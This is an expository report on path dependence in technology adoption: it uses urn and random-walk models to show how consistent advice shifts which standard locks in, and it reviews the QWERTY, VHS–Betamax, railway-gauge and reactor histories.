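In principle, an observer can estimate an urn function by recording what fraction of newcomers choose A at each level of A's share. If A's share rises from 60 to 62 per cent while the market grows from 10,000 to 11,000 adopters, A has gained 820 of the 1,000 newcomers, so the urn function is about 0.82 at a share of 61 per cent. Franchini gives the general formula for a share x that changes smoothly with the number of adopters n, f(x) = x + n·dx/dn, where dx/dn is the change in share per new adopter.

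This method recovers the curve only at shares the market passes through. If A climbs from 50 to 90 per cent, there are no data on how newcomers would have chosen had its share fallen to 30 per cent. Prices and quality also change along the way, so newcomers at 80 per cent face different options from those at 60 per cent. Experimenters have measured such curves under controlled conditions, but Gottfried and Grosskinsky warn that feedback functions "can barely be measured in real systems".

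In *Dynamic Increasing Returns and Innovation Diffusion*, Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2017) made what they believed was the first attempt to match an urn model to historical adoption data. They studied how motor ships replaced steamships in the merchant fleets of Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Spain. In their model, shipowners always follow the majority of the adopters they ask, and the two technologies start with equal chances. They ran 80 simulations for each country, and motor ships won half of them. They then fitted S-shaped growth curves to these winning runs and to the historical record, and found no significant difference between the two in any country.

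The match shows that strong feedback could have produced the historical pattern, but not that it did. Dosi and colleagues assumed the urn function instead of estimating it, and they left out the runs that steam won. An ordinary cost advantage could also produce an S-shaped curve, and Dosi and colleagues quote a 1925 magazine article that put a motor ship's fuel use at 15 tons a day, against 30 for an oil-burning steamer. Their model also gives steam an even chance in each country, yet motor ships came to make up more than half of each of the five fleets. If the countries' outcomes were independent, the probability of this under the model would be 1 in 32.

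Work on patents has similar limits. Sanditov (2005) found that a generalised Pólya urn fits the distribution of citations to American and European patents surprisingly well. Crimaldi, Nutarelli and Ghiglietti model success across patent categories with reinforced processes that influence one another. But a citation is not a choice between rival standards, and a good fit does not establish that early successes caused later ones.

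A Pólya urn that starts with one A ball and one B ball produces every sequence of As and Bs with exactly the same probability as a coin whose fixed bias was picked at random, with every bias equally likely. Early choices influence later ones in the urn, whereas early tosses of the coin only reveal a bias that was there from the start. Nobody can tell the two apart from records of undisturbed choices, however many markets the records cover. An experimenter can tell them apart by adding an A ball to the urn and falsely reporting an extra A toss of the coin, because only the urn's later results will change.

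## How much consistent advice would decide which option wins?

An adviser who always recommends A can be represented in the random-walk and urn models by adding one parameter, the following share f. This is the fraction of adopters who take the recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. Everyone else chooses as before. Unless a source is cited, the results below are this report's own calculations from those models. They show how much advice would matter under the stated assumptions and do not estimate any real adviser's influence.

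### Advice in the random walk

Suppose that R-agents and S-agents are equally common, and that each technology locks in once it is 20 adopters ahead. Without advice, the next person chooses A half of the time. With it, a fraction f choose A because of the advice and half of the rest choose A anyway, so the chance of an A adoption is

p = f + (1 − f)/2 = 1/2 + f/2.

A following share of 2 per cent therefore raises p only from 50 to 51 per cent. To find the effect on the final outcome, write ρ for (1 − p)/p and d for A's adoption lead. The quantity ρ^d changes with every adoption, but its average stays the same, because p·ρ + (1 − p)/ρ = 1. It starts at 1, since the lead starts at zero. If A wins with probability P, it ends at ρ^20 with probability P and at ρ^(−20) otherwise. The average of these two values must also be 1, which gives

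P = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^20).

This is the gambler's ruin problem, the name under which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* refers readers to a proof.

| Following share | A's chance of winning | Average length of the contest, in adoptions | Average number of followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 0 |
| 1% | 60% | 395 | 4 |
| 2% | 69% | 380 | 8 |
| 4% | 83% | 332 | 13 |
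| 10% | 98% | 193 | 19 |

The last column explains the second. Each person who follows the advice adds one to A's lead, while those who ignore it add nothing on average. Because 40 steps separate the two barriers, each follower raises A's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. When 2 per cent of people follow the advice, about eight do so before the contest ends, and about four of them would have chosen A anyway. The advice therefore changes only about four choices, which is enough to raise A's chance from 50 to 69 per cent.

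The formula assumes that advice stops mattering once the lead reaches a barrier. This makes no difference at A's barrier, where everyone chooses A anyway, but at B's barrier some followers might still choose A and reduce B's lead. For the shares of followers in the table, allowing for this would raise A's chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If more than half of adopters kept following the advice, however, they would eventually reverse any lead for B. In that case, the formula holds only if people stop following advice to adopt an option that has clearly lost.

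Followers also differ from the adopters in Arthur's model, who all know what each technology is currently worth to them. The calculation applies to people who don't know this, or who think comparing the technologies isn't worth the trouble.

### Gifts, short campaigns and distant barriers

A modest following share has a large effect in this model mainly because it acts on every adoption until one technology locks in. If 10 per cent of people follow the adviser throughout, A's chance of winning is 98 per cent. If the advice stops after 50 adoptions, it produces five followers on average and A's chance is about 62 per cent. If it stops after 100, the figure is about 73 per cent. Giving A two adopters before the contest starts, with no advice, raises its chance to 55 per cent.

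Arthur thought that tilting the process is especially effective when the preferred option is close to locking in. In this random walk, however, each follower raises that option's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points at any lead between the barriers. When A is 15 ahead, five more followers are enough to lock it in, but A would have won seven times in eight without them.

The distance to the barriers matters more than intuition might suggest. If they are further away, A has to build a larger lead, but the adviser also has more time, and a steady push outgrows the swings of chance. The following share that gives A a 90 per cent chance is therefore smaller when the barriers are further apart:

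| Lead needed for lock-in | Following share for a 90% chance | Average length of the contest, in adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 73 |
| 20 | 5.5% | 290 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 730,000 |

When the following share is small, A's chance of winning depends almost entirely on that share multiplied by the barrier distance. A product of 1.1 gives A about a 90 per cent chance. The bottom row does not prove that one follower in a thousand could decide a large market, because the market might run out of adopters first, and the adviser would have to keep recommending the same option for the whole period.

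### Why consistency matters more than the size of each push

Suppose every adopter follows advice, but each has a different adviser, who is as likely to recommend A as B. A's chance of winning remains 50 per cent, because each adoption is still a fair coin toss. If only 4 per cent of adopters follow advice but all of them are advised to choose A, its chance of winning is 83 per cent.

Independent leanings mostly cancel, as with the firms choosing a record format. Among 1,000 followers, they typically put one option or the other ahead by about 30, whereas 1,000 followers who all hear "choose A" add 1,000 to A's lead.

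Real advice may lie between these extremes. If a fraction c of the recommendations favour A and the rest favour B, then

p = 1/2 + f(2c − 1)/2.

If 20 per cent of adopters follow advice that favours A 60 per cent of the time, the effect is the same as if 4 per cent followed advice that always favoured A. The effect is the share of adopters who follow the advice multiplied by its net lean towards A, which here is 60 minus 40, or 20 per cent. An adviser with many followers therefore has no effect on the odds if its recommendations are evenly divided.

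The number of independent advisers also matters. Suppose that 10 per cent of adopters follow advice, that these followers are split equally among the advisers, and that each adviser picks A or B with a single coin toss. With one adviser, the option it favours wins 98 per cent of the time. With five, the option that most of them favour wins about 78 per cent of the time, and with 100, about 58 per cent. So even if the share of adopters who follow advice stays the same, having fewer advisers makes an arbitrary preference more likely to become the standard. Advisers should be counted separately only if their preferences are independent, because five who share the source of their opinions may behave like one.

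*Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (Holehouse and Pollitt, 2022) describes a model with separate terms for each person's own inclination, an influence that affects everyone equally, such as news reporting, and other people's choices. Advice counts as part of the common influence if it is the same for everyone, and as part of personal inclination if it varies independently between people.

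### Advice against merit

An adviser may favour the worse option. Suppose B is better, and adopters who choose for themselves pick it 55 per cent of the time. With barriers at 20, A then has only a 2 per cent chance of winning without advice. A following share of 5 per cent for A raises this to 14 per cent, and one of about 9 per cent makes the contest even. At 15 per cent, A wins 93 per cent of the time. In general, if unadvised adopters choose the better option with probability b, the following share that cancels its advantage is

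f = 1 − 1/(2b).

If 60 per cent of people would choose one option without advice, the other option would draw level once 17 per cent of people, selected at random, followed advice to choose it. The share needed rises to 33 per cent if 75 per cent would choose the first option, and approaches one half as that figure nears 100 per cent. Advice therefore has the most influence when people have little reason to prefer either option.

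Merit may also affect how large a lead each option needs to win. In the earlier example with dollar values, A needed a lead of 30 and B only 10. The two would have equal chances if about 3 per cent of adopters followed advice to choose A.

Consistent advice can also help the better option win. If B is better but unadvised adopters pick it only 51 per cent of the time, it wins 69 per cent of contests and loses the rest by chance. If 5 per cent of adopters follow advice to pick B, its chance of winning rises to 94 per cent. In a close contest, consistent advice from a well-informed adviser would therefore prevent most accidental victories by the worse option.

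### Proportional feedback

These percentages depend on fixed barriers. In a Pólya urn, where newcomers copy a randomly chosen adopter, there are no barriers, and advice acts much more slowly. If x is A's present share, adding the adviser gives the urn function

f + (1 − f)x.

*Urn models with two types of strategies* (2017) analyses a similar urn, in which a coin toss at each step decides whether the new ball depends on the urn's contents. With permanent advice for A, the probability that the next ball is A exceeds A's current share whenever that share is below 100 per cent. A's market share therefore always approaches 100 per cent if the options are equally good and nobody recommends B.

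The speed follows from Franchini's general result for straight-line urn functions. For this function, the share of the market that A does not hold shrinks in proportion to n^(−f), where n is the number of adopters. Moving A from 50 to 90 per cent cuts that share from 50 to 10 per cent, a factor of five, so the market must grow by a factor of 5^(1/f). When f is 10 per cent, that is 5^10, or roughly ten million. Even moving A from 50 to 60 per cent requires the market to grow ninefold. When f is 50 per cent, A reaches 90 per cent once the market has grown 25-fold.

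Advice has a much larger effect if it starts early. If the urn starts with one adopter of each option and 10 per cent of newcomers follow the adviser from then on, A's average share is about 78 per cent when the market reaches 10,000 adopters. If the adviser starts when each option already has 500 adopters, A's average share at the same market size is only 60 per cent. In both cases, if the adviser then stops, A's average share stays where it is, because an ordinary Pólya urn has no tendency to correct it. Temporary advice can therefore have a permanent effect without giving A the whole market.

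A difference in merit limits what permanent advice can do. Suppose unadvised newcomers would pick B 55 per cent of the time if both options had the same number of adopters. If 10 per cent of newcomers follow advice to pick A, A holds a stable share of 55 per cent. A takes over the whole market only if at least about 18 per cent follow the advice.

### Stronger feedback and tipping shares

Now let an option's attractiveness equal the square of its number of adopters. With advice for A, the urn function becomes

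f + (1 − f)x²/(x² + (1 − x)²).

Without advice, the unstable share between the two outcomes, or tipping share, is 50 per cent. Setting the urn function equal to x shows where it moves. One solution is x = 1, where A has the whole market. The others are

x = [1 + f ± √(1 − 6f + f²)]/4.

The larger of these is the new tipping share, and the smaller is a stable share at which B leads. When f is 10 per cent, the tipping share falls from 50 to about 43.5 per cent. If A starts below this point, its share tends towards 11.5 per cent, most of which comes from the adviser's followers.

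The expression under the square root reaches zero when f is 3 − 2√2, or about 17.2 per cent. Above this level, B has no stable share, and A eventually takes the market from any starting point. Arthur described a similar threshold for subsidies, above which a subsidy would drive out the dominant option.

*The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) reaches the same threshold with a different model, which repeatedly divides a population into random groups of three. Everyone adopts their group's majority opinion except "inflexibles", who never change theirs. If all the inflexibles support A and make up a fraction f of the population, the equation for the stable and tipping shares is identical to the one above. The 17 per cent threshold is therefore the same whether a market grows or people in a fixed population change their minds.

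It does depend on the strength of feedback. Franchini also describes a rule under which some people follow the majority of a small sample and the rest choose independently. If the sample contains three adopters and everyone else follows the adviser, the threshold falls to one ninth, or about 11 per cent:

| Following share | Tipping share for A, squared feedback | Tipping share for A, majority of three |
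|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 47% | 44% |
| 10% | 43.5% | 33% |
| 15% | 37.5% | None |
| 20% | None | None |

Near an even split, squared feedback doubles a small lead in share, while asking three people multiplies it by about 1.5. This weaker response makes B easier to dislodge once it is ahead. If everyone who didn't follow the advice always chose the leader, the advice could dislodge B only if more than half of adopters followed it. Stronger feedback therefore makes advice more effective while the market is evenly divided and less effective once B leads.

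The speed of change differs as much as the threshold. With squared feedback and a following share of 10 per cent, A rises from 50 to 90 per cent once the market has grown about thirtyfold, compared with ten-million-fold under proportional feedback. But if A starts at 20 per cent, even a following share of 20 per cent, which is above the threshold, takes it to 50 per cent only after the market has grown about 3,000-fold. Galam and Jacobs found similarly slow progress, with A taking 15 rounds to rise from 20 per cent to a majority.

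The wait can be even longer when advice is weak. The overview *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) reports a result by Cruciani and colleagues on networks where people adopt the majority view around them, with some bias towards one option. If the bias is below a threshold, an initial majority for the other option very probably lasts for a time that grows faster than any power of the number of people. Weak advice that arrives late may therefore have almost no effect on a market that works this way.

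A real difference in quality can make a contest last longer. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, measured a contest's length by the last time the options were tied. With squared feedback and equal options, the chance that the last tie comes after time t falls in proportion to t^(−3/2). If one option is better, the chance falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t. A likely reason is that the better option sometimes falls behind by chance and takes a long time to catch up. Jiang and colleagues also found that such contests have few ties, so a long period without a change of leader doesn't show that the contest is over.

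### Opposed advisers

Suppose a second adviser always recommends B. If fractions fA and fB of adopters follow the two advisers, the random walk gives

p = 1/2 + (fA − fB)/2.

Advice affects A's chance of winning only through the difference between the share of adopters who follow advice to choose A and the share who follow advice to choose B. If the shares are 10 and 8 per cent, A has a 69 per cent chance. The chance is the same if they are 40 and 38 per cent, or 2 per cent and zero. Competition between advisers therefore keeps advice from favouring one option only if their followings are nearly equal, and they must be closer to equal when the barriers are further apart.

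In the proportional urn, A's share instead settles at fA/(fA + fB). If fA is 10 per cent and fB is 8 per cent, A ends up with 56 per cent of the market. If fB is 1 per cent, A ends up with 91 per cent, so even a small following for B keeps A from taking the whole market.

Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, found the same ratio in a population of fixed size whose members keep copying randomly chosen others, except for "zealots", who never change their opinion. Mobilia and colleagues also found that the size of the fluctuations depends on the number of zealots, not the size of the population. With one zealot on each side, every division of opinion is equally likely. By their formula, 50 zealots on each side would usually keep even a very large population within about five percentage points of an even split.

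Galam and Jacobs found that when two equal groups of inflexibles each exceed 25 per cent, the population always returns to an even split, because too few people are left to follow the majority. Below that level, small differences between the groups have large effects. With 17 per cent for A and 15 per cent for B, A's tipping share is 47 per cent. If A's group grows to just over 20.5 per cent, B no longer has a stable share. These results also apply to advisers' followers under strong feedback, because the squared-feedback urn has the same stable and tipping shares. An unopposed adviser needs an advantage of 17.2 percentage points to remove the rival's stable share, but 5.5 points is enough when 15 per cent of adopters follow an opposing adviser.

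### What one would have to measure

Applying these models to a real market would require at least five measurements. One is the following share, which is smaller than the rate at which people agree with the advice, because some would have chosen the recommended option anyway. Suppose an experimenter gives the advice to a random group of adopters. If a fraction p₀ choose A without the advice and p₁ choose it with the advice, the following share among those who receive it is

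f = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

If only some adopters consult the adviser, the share of the whole market that follows its advice is the fraction who consult it multiplied by the fraction of those who follow it. For example, if 40 per cent of adopters consult the adviser and a quarter of them follow its advice, 10 per cent of the market follows it.

Small following shares are hard to detect. A share of 2 per cent raises the chance that an otherwise undecided adopter chooses A from 50 to 51 per cent. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Yet the same share gives A a 69 per cent chance of winning in the random walk with barriers at 20. A trial with a few hundred participants could therefore find no significant effect even though the advice was strong enough to influence which standard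 won.

Measuring the consistency of advice means estimating c, the fraction of recommendations across all advisers that favour A, weighted by how many people follow each adviser. This requires a record of what different adopters are told, because asking one adviser the same question many times would not show whether the others favour the same option.

Barrier distance and feedback strength depend on the adopters. An investigator could ask how large a lead, or what market share, would persuade people to give up the option they prefer, and the answer will vary between markets. Holehouse and Pollitt suggest that advertising matters more than other people's choices when consumers compare similar cereals, while other people's choices probably matter more in an election. An adviser could influence the cereal market more easily at any time, but the result would be less likely to last after the advice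 stopped.

Duration covers both how long the adviser keeps recommending the same option and how long the contest stays open. In Arthur's model, adopters choose only once, so lock-in is permanent. In the model Holehouse and Pollitt solved, people can change their minds, so lock-in lasts a long time but eventually ends. They note that many social and economic systems take longer to reach equilibrium than any economically relevant period. For such a market, it is more useful to know how many years an early lead lasts than to know the theoretical final market share.

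## Did small events decide the keyboard, the video recorder and other standards?

Adoption models show that a few early choices can decide a standard if the contest is close and increasing returns are strong. Whether this has happened to real standards is a historical question, and economists have argued most about the typewriter keyboard, which Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a paradigm case of path dependence. The usual layout, QWERTY, is named after the first six letters of its top row. Its best-known rival is the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, which August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s.

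### How QWERTY took the lead

David traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who built a typewriter in the 1860s. Its keys swung metal typebars up towards the paper from below, where the typist could not see them. Typebars that rose in quick succession tended to jam, and the typist might then print a string of the same letter before noticing. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to make jams rarer. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics almost completed the layout within a few months.

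If Sholes wanted to prevent jams, as David says, he was removing something that slowed typists down. In a popular version of the story, he was instead trying to slow them down. Parkinson (1972) repeated this version in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard* while campaigning for the rival layout.

One late change seems to have had a commercial purpose. Remington's mechanics moved R into the top row, which then contained every letter a salesman needed to type the brand name, "Type Writer". If the 26 letters had been placed at random, the chance of all seven different letters in that name landing in a row of ten would have been about 1 in 5,500. The layout developed from an alphabetical one and was never random, but the figure makes pure coincidence hard to believe. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and computer searches to test several stories about QWERTY's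 origins and evolution, and concluded that the evidence strongly supports path dependence.

In 1880 the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and inventors were finding other ways to build a typewriter. Lucien Crandall put the type on a revolving sleeve, so there were no typebars to jam. The Hammond and Blickensderfer machines came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to write over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, even though the original reason for it was disappearing.

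David's explanation is touch typing, or typing without looking at the keys. It appeared in the late 1880s, and the first schools and manuals taught it for QWERTY. An office manager who wanted trained typists therefore had a reason to buy QWERTY machines, and each new machine gave beginners another reason to learn QWERTY. It became cheaper for makers to change a keyboard, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so makers adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little incentive to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

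In David's account, the early event that mattered was the first typing teachers' choice of keyboard. Their influence looks more like consistent advice than a random accident, because they steered many beginners towards the same layout. David thought QWERTY's initial lead was very slender and that expectations may have magnified it. He presented the story only as an illustration and said it could not establish how much of the world works this way.

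### Did a typing contest settle the matter?

Popular histories credit QWERTY's success to a typing contest held in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer from Salt Lake City, touch-typed on a Remington with a QWERTY keyboard and beat Louis Taub, who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. According to these histories, nobody else could touch-type at the time, so rival manufacturers could not rebut Remington's claim that its layout was the best.

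Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the whole case against QWERTY in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and later summarised their evidence in *Reason* magazine's *Typing Errors* (1996). They searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many contests and demonstrations, with several typewriter makers claiming the speed record. McGurrin won a New York contest shortly after Cincinnati with 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr was close behind at 95.2 and M. Grant at 93.8. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and George McBride, also on a Caligraph, typed 129 words a minute blindfolded.

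David did not claim that a single victory decided the standard, which would be implausible with so many contests. Puffert explains that David gave the Cincinnati contest the modest role of helping to show that touch typing worked, at a time when schools taught it only for QWERTY. McBride's blindfolded typing shows that a typist could learn the skill on another layout, but David's argument depends on how many people had the chance to do so.

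Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of better keyboards could have supplied typists trained to use them. Offices that bought typewriters in the 1880s and 1890s generally had no typists yet, and even in 1923 typewriter makers ran placement services for typists. Puffert replies that Liebowitz and Margolis gave no evidence that makers actually offered such training when QWERTY was becoming dominant. Whether they did matters more than the result of any typing contest, because if many did, each layout would have had its own supply of typists and David's mechanism would have been weak.

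### The Navy and government retraining tests

David's main evidence for Dvorak's superiority came from a US Navy test completed in 1944. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at 32 words a minute and averaged 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists, who began at 29 words a minute, improved by 28 per cent with further training on QWERTY. David reports that the Navy concluded that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

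Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. A typist who becomes 75 per cent faster can do in an eight-hour day what used to take her 14 hours. She gains six hours a day, which makes up for 83 hours of training in about 14 days. But this calculation attributes the whole improvement to the keyboard, and some of it would have come from 83 hours of practice on any keyboard.

The QWERTY group should have shown how much practice alone achieves, but Liebowitz and Margolis found several reasons to distrust the comparison:

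- The Navy did not explain how it chose either group. The Dvorak typists were slow for people with above-average dexterity, so they probably had a lot of room to improve.
- Three QWERTY typists had initial scores of zero, so the Navy averaged that group's first four tests and its last four. For the Dvorak group, it used only the first and last tests. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.
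- The foreword mentioned two earlier experiments and dismissed them as not "truly fair tests".
- Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak himself had conducted the experiment. Dvorak owned the patent on the keyboard.

The QWERTY comparison may also have been an afterthought. *U.S. Navy Report on Dvorak*, a This is True page that sells reprints, lists the comparison as a supplement to the earlier report, though the page calls the whole work "complete and objective".

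Correcting the early scores alone would not remove Dvorak's advantage. The QWERTY group's reported gain was about 8 words a minute, so the corrected gain would be at most about 16, compared with 24 for the Dvorak group. However, the Navy had not matched the two groups, so even this smaller difference may not be due to the keyboard.

The ten-day figure also fits badly with how employers behaved. David's point about typists taking their skills elsewhere could explain why firms would refuse an investment that took years to pay for itself, but not one that took ten days, since firms would then profit even from typists who left after a month.

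In the mid-1950s the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, asked Strong to check the earlier results. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. He then gave them further training alongside ten equally skilled typists who practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and Strong concluded that retraining on Dvorak would never repay its cost.

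Strong's test had a better comparison group than the Navy's, but only ten people in each group. The Dvorak typists had also spent over 100 hours relearning to type just before the extra training, while the QWERTY typists had done no such retraining, so one group may have had more room to improve than the other. Above all, everyone in the test already knew QWERTY, so Strong could show whether a government office should retrain its staff, but not which layout would have been better for people who had never typed.

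### How much would a better layout gain?

Two later tests came out much closer to Strong's result than to the Navy's:

| Test | Training on Dvorak | Speed afterwards, compared with old QWERTY speed |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 83 hours | 175% |
| General Services Administration, mid-1950s | Over 100 hours | About 100% |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 104 hours | 102.6% |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours | 97.6% |

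Neither of the later tests included typists who practised on QWERTY for the same time, so both may overstate Dvorak's advantage. According to Puffert, the studies of hand and finger movements that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put that advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman told Puffert that QWERTY was about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives.

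These gains are worth less to people who already type than to beginners, because experienced typists have to retrain. Suppose a typist loses 100 hours to retraining and then types 10 per cent faster. She needs 1,000 hours of typing, or about six months of full-time work, to recover the lost time. If she types only 2 per cent faster, she needs 5,000 hours. Someone who types for one hour each working day would need about four years at 10 per cent and 20 years at 2 per cent. A beginner has no old skill to replace, so even 2 per cent would be worth having if both kinds of keyboard were equally common.

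The evidence therefore supports Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that the market has not ignored an enormous and easy improvement. They add that computer users need almost nothing except retraining to switch layouts, yet few have done so. This also suggests that the gain is small compared with the trouble of relearning. It is weak evidence about whether typists in the 1890s would have done better to start with another layout, because nearly all the people who now decline to switch have already learned QWERTY.

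### VHS and Betamax

We know more about the contest between video recorder formats, because large companies owned both formats and left better records of what they were trying to do. Liebowitz and Margolis describe it in detail in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Sony introduced Betamax in April 1975 with tapes that lasted one hour. It had already offered the format to two rivals, Matsushita and its subsidiary JVC, hoping to establish a common standard. When the companies met to compare their machines in April 1976, Sony's representatives saw that JVC's Video Home System, or VHS, was strikingly similar to their own.

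The main difference was the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one no bigger than a paperback so that it would be easy to carry. JVC chose a larger cassette that could record for two hours. Matsushita blamed the thirty-minute tape for the failure of one of its earlier recorders. The companies could not agree on a format, and JVC brought out VHS in 1976.

Both sides then looked for partners. Sony let the television maker Zenith sell Betamax machines under the Zenith name, and later recruited Toshiba and Sanyo. Matsushita approached the American company RCA, which wanted a recorder that could tape a whole football game (about three hours). Six weeks later, Matsushita had a working machine that could record for four hours. Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi also joined the VHS side.

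RCA began selling its VHS recorder in the United States in the summer of 1977 for $1,000, and Zenith responded by cutting the price of its Betamax model to $996. Sony had dominated the American market almost alone for nearly two years, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By mid-1979 VHS was ahead by more than two to one in the United States. Betamax's world share had fallen to 12 per cent by 1983, and a year later Sony was the only manufacturer that had not adopted VHS.

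In a 1990 magazine article, Arthur attributed VHS's win over Betamax to increasing returns in film rental. Shops stocked more films in the more popular format, which led more people to buy recorders that used it. He added that if Betamax was technically better, as many believed, the market had not chosen the best outcome. But *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, rated VHS's picture quality higher in two reviews, Betamax's higher in one, and the two equal in a fourth.

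Film rental also came too late to have given VHS its lead. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) dates Betamax's fall into second place to 1978. According to Puffert's summary, the paper found that the rental market emerged only after VHS was well ahead. Rental did reinforce the lead, and it explains why Sony eventually gave up Betamax instead of keeping it as an alternative.

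Cusumano and colleagues trace VHS's early lead to three choices by the companies. JVC shared its format with several major competitors, the VHS group quickly built a large manufacturing capacity, and JVC favoured playing time over compactness. Suppliers and distributors then backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it and expected it to win. Rosenbloom, one of Cusumano's co-authors, told Puffert that many in the industry foresaw a market for recorded films.

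Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's win over Betamax almost entirely to playing time. In their account, each side soon matched the other's prices and improvements, but VHS always offered longer recordings. It reached four hours when Betamax reached two, and eight when Betamax reached five. They also note that VHS won in the United States, Europe and Japan, as one would expect if buyers everywhere wanted longer tapes.

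Playing time explains well how VHS took the lead, because it answered a need that buyers and distributors had already expressed. It explains Betamax's near disappearance less well. A five-hour tape can hold any film or football game, so playing time should have mattered less by the early 1980s, when Betamax's share was still falling. Liebowitz later replied that the larger cassette remained an advantage, since the tape could run faster and give a better picture for the same playing time. That may have kept VHS slightly ahead on quality, but the belief that everyone else would choose VHS is a more likely reason for a manufacturer to abandon Betamax altogether.

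The early history of Betamax also shows that being first does not guarantee lock-in. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the American market under different conditions and found no irreversible critical mass, the point at which adoption is supposed to sustain itself. Sony's own manoeuvres interrupted the trend only temporarily. The events that mattered were mostly major, deliberate decisions by large firms, such as Sony's choice of a small cassette.

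### A mining engineer and a submarine programme

Railway gauge comes closer to Arthur's model, because no company owned the competing gauges and early builders couldn't foresee how the network would grow. Stephenson used the gauge he knew from the coal tramways for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many early railways in Britain, continental Europe and North America followed that line's example. Puffert argues that if the rivals had won, or if Stephenson had gained his experience on almost any other mining tramway, the history of railway gauge would have been different, perhaps very different.

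This push came from an identifiable source and acted on many early adopters in the same direction. Builders who copied Stephenson's line copied its gauge too, so he did not have to persuade each railway separately. Their reasons for trusting his example had little to do with the distance between the rails.

Even so, his gauge did not spread everywhere. From the late 1830s, locomotive builders found it too narrow for the more powerful engines they wanted to build, and railways in several new regions chose broader gauges. Changes in locomotive design soon removed much of the broader gauges' advantage. By the 1860s engineers in rugged country had begun to prefer narrow gauges, which allow sharper curves and so need fewer bridges and tunnels. Each region's gauge depended on when its first railways were built and who happened to be in charge. Later lines then matched their neighbours, so temporary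 conditions produced lasting differences. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each.

The light-water reactor, now the dominant design for nuclear power stations, got a much larger push. Puffert summarises the economist Robin Cowan's 1990 account. Engineers adapted the design from nuclear submarine power plants. The Cold War made it politically valuable to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology, so the design went into service quickly, before anyone knew which type of reactor was most efficient. Engineers then learned from each light-water reactor they built, which made the same design the rational choice for the next one.

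Cowan argued that there are scientific and engineering reasons to think other reactor designs might have turned out better with the same amount of development. This is difficult to test because they never received it. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar objection to the claim that electric cars could have overtaken petrol cars if manufacturers had concentrated on them from the start. They say no one can prove or disprove it, because it depends on what people would have learned. The same objection applies to the claim that light-water reactors are inferior, but not to the claim that the submarine programme gave them their lead.

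Reactors are therefore evidence that an early sponsor can influence a lasting standard, but not that a small nudge would have been enough, because a government programme can pay for the first several steps of learning. Stephenson's choice of gauge is the better example of a small decision with lasting effects, although its reach depended on the prominence of his railway.

### Three degrees of path dependence

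Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence help to show how these cases are alike and how they differ. A lasting early choice is first-degree if it does no harm, second-degree if people could not have known better, and third-degree if they passed up a feasible improvement.

The table gives the classification that best fits the evidence above, and what would change it.

| Standard | Degree | What would change the classification |
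|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | First or second, depending on how much better another layout would have been for beginners | Proof that people in the 1890s knew of a better layout and could have agreed on it, or that switching pays today (third) |
| VHS | First | Proof that Betamax would have served most buyers better (second or third) |
| Light-water reactors | Second, if Cowan is right about the alternatives | Proof that no other design would have done better (first) |
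| Stephenson's gauge | Second | Proof that railways knew conversion would repay its full cost and still didn't convert (third) |

None of the four is a clear third-degree case. Liebowitz and Margolis expect such cases to be rare because somebody could profit from correcting the mistake. They illustrate this with an example of Arthur's in which option A is worth 10 to each of its first ten adopters, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on, while option B starts at 4 and rises by 3 for each further ten. They treat the options as towns and the adopters as firms, and suppose that 100 firms will come and that a landowner in each town can collect all the benefits as rent. The owner of A could then spend up to 1,450 to attract the firms, and the owner of B up to 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, but the payoffs add up to 1,750.) B's owner can outbid A's, so the better town wins despite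 its slow start.

This argument applies only where someone owns the standard, can foresee its later benefits and can collect enough of them. JVC and Matsushita roughly fit that description. Nobody owned the railway gauges, and an early railway that chose a good gauge could not have charged all the later railways that benefited.

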